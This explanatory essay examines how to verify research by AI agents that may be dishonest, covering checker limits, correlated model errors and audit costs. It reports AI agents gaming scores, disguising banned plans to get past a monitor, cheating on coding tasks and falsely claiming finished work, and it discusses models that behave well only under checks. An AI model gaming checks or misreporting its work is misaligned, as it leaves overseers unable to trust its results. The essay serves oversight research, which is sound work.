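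A fabricator can use the same checker to find and remove every inconsistency it reports. Suppose a paper has ten detectable faults, and the author corrects the four that the checker finds. A journal that runs the same checker will tend to miss the other six. Models vary from run to run, so the journal may find one or two more, but the author can repeat the check as often as the journal can. A clean report then mainly shows that the author had access to the checker.

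Using several different checkers makes this harder, but they can miss the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview with six models, each of which found between 33.0 and 71.6 per cent of the planted errors. All six missed the same 16.7 per cent of the errors, a figure that would have been below 1 per cent if their misses had been independent. Some of those errors may be hard for any reader, but models trained on similar material may also share misconceptions.

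This matters most when the author is also an AI. An agent that misunderstands a statistical test will repeat the error in its paper, and a checker built on the same model may well accept it. Skepthical combines models from three companies, which should help. But Zubeldia and colleagues warn that scientific review could come to depend on a few providers, and that authors could learn to exploit a checker's known weaknesses.

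### Checking the work behind the paper

Luo and colleagues found that a checker works better when it can examine the code and logs as well as the paper, as FabScore can. *Beyond the Text* explains why such a tool should both read the code and run it.

Suppose an AI agent reports that its new program classified 84 per cent of images correctly. If the agent wrote the number 84 into the code, running the code will reproduce the result, and only someone who reads the code will notice that it measures nothing. But if the code looks right and the program scores 71 per cent, someone has to run it to discover the problem.

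*Beyond the Text* introduces ReAgent, a tool that inspects a paper's code and runs its experiments. It first records the dataset, settings, measure and reported result for each claim in the paper. It then looks for the code that should have produced the result and notes missing or inconsistent parts. Next, it runs the experiment and saves the commands, settings and output, so that a person can trace how it reached each verdict. It may make small repairs, such as correcting a file path, but it may not change the method. Otherwise it might get a faulty experiment to work and credit the original agent with the result.

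AI can check human research in this way too, when the authors share their data and code. An AI agent has rerun code from papers in two business journals. Other agents write new code from a paper's description, which can reveal missing steps. But a matching result does not show that the authors' own code did what they described.

An AI agent can cheaply repeat a study with new data if the experiment takes place entirely on a computer, for instance by generating new test cases. To replicate the heart trial, though, somebody would have to recruit new patients and follow them for two years. AI may help plan such a trial and analyse its results, but it cannot shorten the follow-up period.

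Missing files also limit these tools. ReAgent's developers had to leave out about half the repositories they examined. They rightly classed these as unverifiable rather than inconsistent, since files can be missing for innocent reasons. But if there is no penalty for missing files, a dishonest author can avoid the audit by withholding them.

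## What should be required before relying on research by an AI that may be dishonest?

The limits of AI checkers matter a great deal in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Some researchers propose having AI agents do much of this research, and a false but reassuring result could lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is hopeful about alignment research that relies on experiments. He compares it with "normal science", such as biology, physics and mathematics, where he thinks people have a fairly good record of telling sound research from unsound. He credits this record to experiments, which keep theories in line with the facts, and to formal methods such as proof. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant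 future, where people can judge an argument only by thinking about it and often keep disagreeing.

### How far the record depended on honest authors

People built that record mostly by judging work whose authors were trying to get things right. The animal studies of brain haemorrhage were normal science too, with experiments and peer review, yet 40 per cent of the articles had suspicious images. In the simple model of honesty and checking, checks that are adequate when nearly all authors are honest fail badly when only half are. Carlsmith's two explanations therefore don't apply equally well to AI. A formal proof protects readers from a dishonest author as well as a careless one, but an experiment does so only if someone other than the author runs it.

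Carlsmith recognizes much of this problem when he distinguishes between judging an output, such as a paper, and judging the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's detailed, consistent alibi, but only because she thinks he could not have invented it. If Bob were far cleverer, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. A manager's review may catch an employee's accidental bugs but miss deliberately hidden ones, so the manager also needs evidence that the employee isn't hiding any. Carlsmith concedes that such evidence of good faith often exists for human researchers and may be harder to get for AI.

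He suggests getting it by studying how an AI behaves on work that people can judge. If a model trained on easy physics problems also answers moderately hard ones honestly and well, that is some evidence about how it will handle problems too hard for anyone to check. But this approach fails if the model behaves well only where it expects people to check.

Unlike most biology experiments, alignment experiments run on computers, so another team can repeat many of them in hours, without patients or animals. Carlsmith's optimism about them is reasonable if another team actually repeats them.

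### Errors that nobody intended

Research can mislead even if its author does not intend to deceive. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. They assume that the agents are not pursuing a hidden objective, and argue that the plan could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

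Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine results. They imagine ten papers by AI agents, each suggesting that a new model is not scheming. Suppose each paper's test gives a reassuring result 80 per cent of the time if the model is safe and 20 per cent of the time if it is scheming. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely, and treats the ten results as independent, will put the chance of scheming at about one in a million. But suppose all ten tests share an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, each test gives a reassuring result 80 per cent of the time whether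 or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9 per cent, and another hundred papers with the same assumption would not lower it.

Readers could give less weight to papers by AI, and the main harm would then be wasted effort instead of false confidence. That would help, but they would have to know how much less weight to give. If they treated each reassuring result as twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one, instead of four times as likely, they would still put the chance of scheming at only one in a thousand.

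In most fields, later work corrects mistakes in research. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible ether. Physicists gave up the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory, and the delay did little harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on later correction, because people might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

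### Research that a computer can score

A researcher's honesty matters less when someone else can score the result. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten measurable faults in small language models, such as deception and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Each agent proposed a training method and trained a model with it for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the model. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

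The agents had few chances to misreport. Before training, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which the system froze so that the agent could not change the description to fit the result. An AI monitor compared this paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. The operating system prevented the agents from accessing the hidden test.

Some agents still tried to cheat, and Chen and colleagues confirmed this in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it imitated the format of the tests in its training data while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan. Some attempts combined these tricks. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the researchers reported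 as the best for any fault.

The true rate of cheating may be higher. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so a trick it doesn't recognise as cheating would not appear in the count. Chen and colleagues add that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers made proposals for. This is weak evidence that agents are better researchers, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150.

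Relying on scores also catches only the problems that the scores measure. One check was meant to reject methods that made a model less capable, but it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The models' instruction-following scores dropped in all ten cases, but never by enough to fail the check. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to the hard-to-judge work that concerns Bowkis and colleagues, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

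### What an AI author lacks

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that philosophers' usual accounts of trust in science do not fit AI. According to those accounts, including Hardwig's, scientists can trust only someone who can answer for what they do. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can still trust the engineers who do. But many AI systems reach their results in ways that nobody fully understands, including their developers. Koskinen gives the example of a small printed patch that makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the picture, and it is not entirely clear why. She concludes that scientists now depend on such systems much as they depend on colleagues, but that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them.

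*Of Opaque Oracles*, a reply to Koskinen, argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting it if tests have shown it to be reliable for the purpose. Its example is AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The argument is convincing for AlphaFold2, because laboratories can measure a protein's shape and compare it with the prediction. But a research agent makes many different kinds of claim, and may behave differently if it recognises a test.

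Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), replies that developers can be held responsible for an opaque system's results. They can, but a large company loses almost nothing when its system invents one number in a stranger's paper.

Human authors who cheat risk their careers, but an AI agent has no career to lose. Its developer could retrain or withdraw it, but nobody knows whether that prospect affects what it does. Most known human frauds came to light because a colleague spoke up, but an agent may work alone or only with copies of itself. A supervising agent can catch invented results, but it may share the fault if it runs on the same model. A dishonest model can also write thousands of papers, far more than a dishonest scientist could.

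In some ways, an AI is easier to check than a person. Software can save every command an agent gives and every file it changes. Another team can give a fresh copy the same task and see whether it reports the same result. Developers can also test its honesty thousands of times on tasks where they already know the truth, which no university could do with a professor. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, and the model tried to cheat on 45 per cent of them. In a similar OpenAI test, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished the task 29 per cent of the time.

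### What ten checks can show

Because one model can write many papers, checking a few of them gives some evidence about the rest. Suppose a check catches 30 per cent of false papers. If every paper from a model is false, ten checks have about a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But if only 1 per cent of its papers are false, each check has a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a false one, and ten checks have only about a 3 per cent chance. Raising that to 95 per cent would take about 1,000 checks, or about 330 with a more thorough check that caught 90 per cent of false papers.

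Random checks can quickly expose a model that always lies, but not one that rarely does. A model that lies in 1% of its papers will produce about 100 false ones in 10,000, and these could include the papers that matter most. Someone who plans to act on a particular paper should have that paper checked, however well the model has done on others.

The 97 per cent figure also holds only if each check has an independent chance of catching the model. A model that always falsifies its results in the same way may pass the same check every time. If the check can recognise only three of ten equally likely kinds of falsification, and the model always uses one kind, running the check ten times still gives only a 30 per cent chance of exposing it. Ten different kinds of check would be more likely to catch it.

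### When copies agree

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than independent replication. Suppose a model misapplies a statistical test in ten of every 100 papers. A reviewer who independently overlooks one such mistake in ten will leave one faulty paper undetected, while a copy of the model that overlooks nine in ten will leave nine.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows why averaging does not solve this. In the study, small models made rough numerical estimates. Estimates from copies of one model varied independently around their average, but that average could be wrong, and different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Averaging the answers of 15 models would have made the typical error nearly four times smaller if their errors had been independent, but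 on one set of questions it did not reduce the error at all.

Models from different companies also share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared confident wrong answers on difficult science questions. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors.

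Some of these shared errors may come from badly written questions, and agreement on a multiple-choice test is not the same as agreement on a research paper. But copies of a model could share dishonesty as well as mistakes. Two human fraudsters have to agree to cover for each other, and either might reveal the fraud. If training has taught a model to leave out failed experiments, one copy may omit them from a paper and another may approve it without the two communicating.

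### Matching the checks to the risk

How much checking is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a paper has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and a $3,000 audit would catch 80 per cent of false papers. The audit is worth paying for if relying on a false paper would cost more than $75,000 (3,000 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8)). A hospital choosing a drug needs such an audit, which a company choosing the colour of a button can skip.

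People cannot closely inspect everything that agents produce. In Anthropic's project, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for its experiments, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, the price of 6.4 hours of a researcher's time. Divided among 150 methods, that time comes to about two and a half minutes each. Software has to do most of the routine checking so that people can spend their time on the results someone will act on.

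The table below combines the cost of being wrong with the earlier ranking of results by how much trust they require.

| Kind of result | If a mistake is cheap to undo | If a mistake could do serious or lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Proof, factorisation or counterexample | Run the check | Also run a second checker, and have a person read the formal statement |
| Experiment on a computer | Keep complete logs where the agent can't edit them, fix the plan in advance, and rerun a random sample | Rerun every important result, then have a separate team write new code and test it on data the agent never saw |
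| Analysis of existing data | Get the data from their original source and rerun the analysis | Also have someone repeat the analysis without seeing the agent's version |
| Trial, laboratory experiment or field observation | Keep the instrument's own records and name a person who was present | Inspect the original records and wait for another team to replicate the result |
| Judgement based on many results | List the assumptions the results share | Don't act on the AI's judgement alone; have people test the shared assumptions separately, and delay if they can't |

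Current practice falls short of the second row. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that code had been released for 83 per cent of them. Only 38 per cent had either run logs or random seeds available, the seeds being the starting numbers that let someone repeat a run exactly. Without logs, an outsider may be able to rerun the experiment an agent reported but can't see how many others it tried.

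The last row is the hardest to satisfy. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions that only experts can answer, to see whether AI help leads non-experts to the right answer. They also propose having one team tell an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. This would show which errors get past the checks before anyone has to rely on those checks.

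### What journals ask for now

Journals mostly rely on disclosure and on holding a human responsible for the work. Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, explains that the publisher Elsevier lets authors use AI but holds them fully responsible for everything they submit. They must declare how they used it to prepare the manuscript. If they used it in the research itself, they must describe this in the methods section in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The NeurIPS conference had a looser rule in 2025, which allowed any tool and asked authors to describe language models only if they were an important, original or non-standard part of the method.

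Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed disclosures. He begins by disclosing that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for legal precedents and remind him of words, among other things. An honest disclosure shows readers where to look for errors, but a dishonest author can leave things out. For its 2026 position paper track, NeurIPS warned that substantially AI-written submissions left reviewers "little choice but to rely upon author declarations".

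Making a person responsible for the research restores some of the deterrence that an AI author lacks. In the Chinese news report *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*, 岳 (2026) describes an engineering journal that will retract any published paper with invented references. The journal will also bar all of the paper's authors from its society's journals for three to five years, or permanently in some cases. This gives authors a strong reason to check each reference, which takes minutes.

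Checking an experiment takes much longer. Someone who needs a week to verify an AI-written paper can vouch for about 50 a year, but the AI system FARS wrote 100 in under ten days. An author who signs more papers than they can check risks vouching for bad work, and is penalized only if somebody else finds the problem. Journals could require authors to deposit the agent's logs, which would make problems easier for others to find.

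Some journals go further and refuse AI-led work. 岳 (2026) reports in *多家期刊发布AI使用规范* that a Chinese journal on vocational education does not accept papers written independently or mainly by AI. That may be sensible for research a journal cannot check. In mathematics, the same rule would exclude the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, even though Lean has checked every step.

### Is this a double standard?

Nobody requires a human scientist to record every keystroke or pass secret honesty tests. Peters thinks it may be too much to demand full transparency from AI before trusting it, since people are opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues make a similar argument about automated decisions. Koskinen replies that science does not accept the hidden workings of a person's mind as justification either. A scientist has to offer reasons that others can examine. With an opaque AI system, there may be no such reasons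 apart from its output.

This reply works well when the AI's output is itself the evidence, as when a classifier decides which cells are cancerous. It is weaker against an agent that supplies its data and code, because others can examine them regardless of who wrote them. But readers still lack most of what they would know about a human author, such as who trained her, how her earlier results held up, and what she would lose by lying. They need other evidence to be equally confident. Logs and reruns can provide some of it, and logs cost almost nothing to keep.

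Human researchers face similar demands when the stakes are high. Drug regulators compare trial reports with hospital records, and they don't exempt doctors with good reputations. Some of the requirements for AI would improve human research too, especially keeping raw data where the author can't change them.

An AI could face looser requirements as it builds a good record, but that record applies only to one version of one model. Claude Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 in the audit by Lee and colleagues, so each new model needs its own honesty tests.
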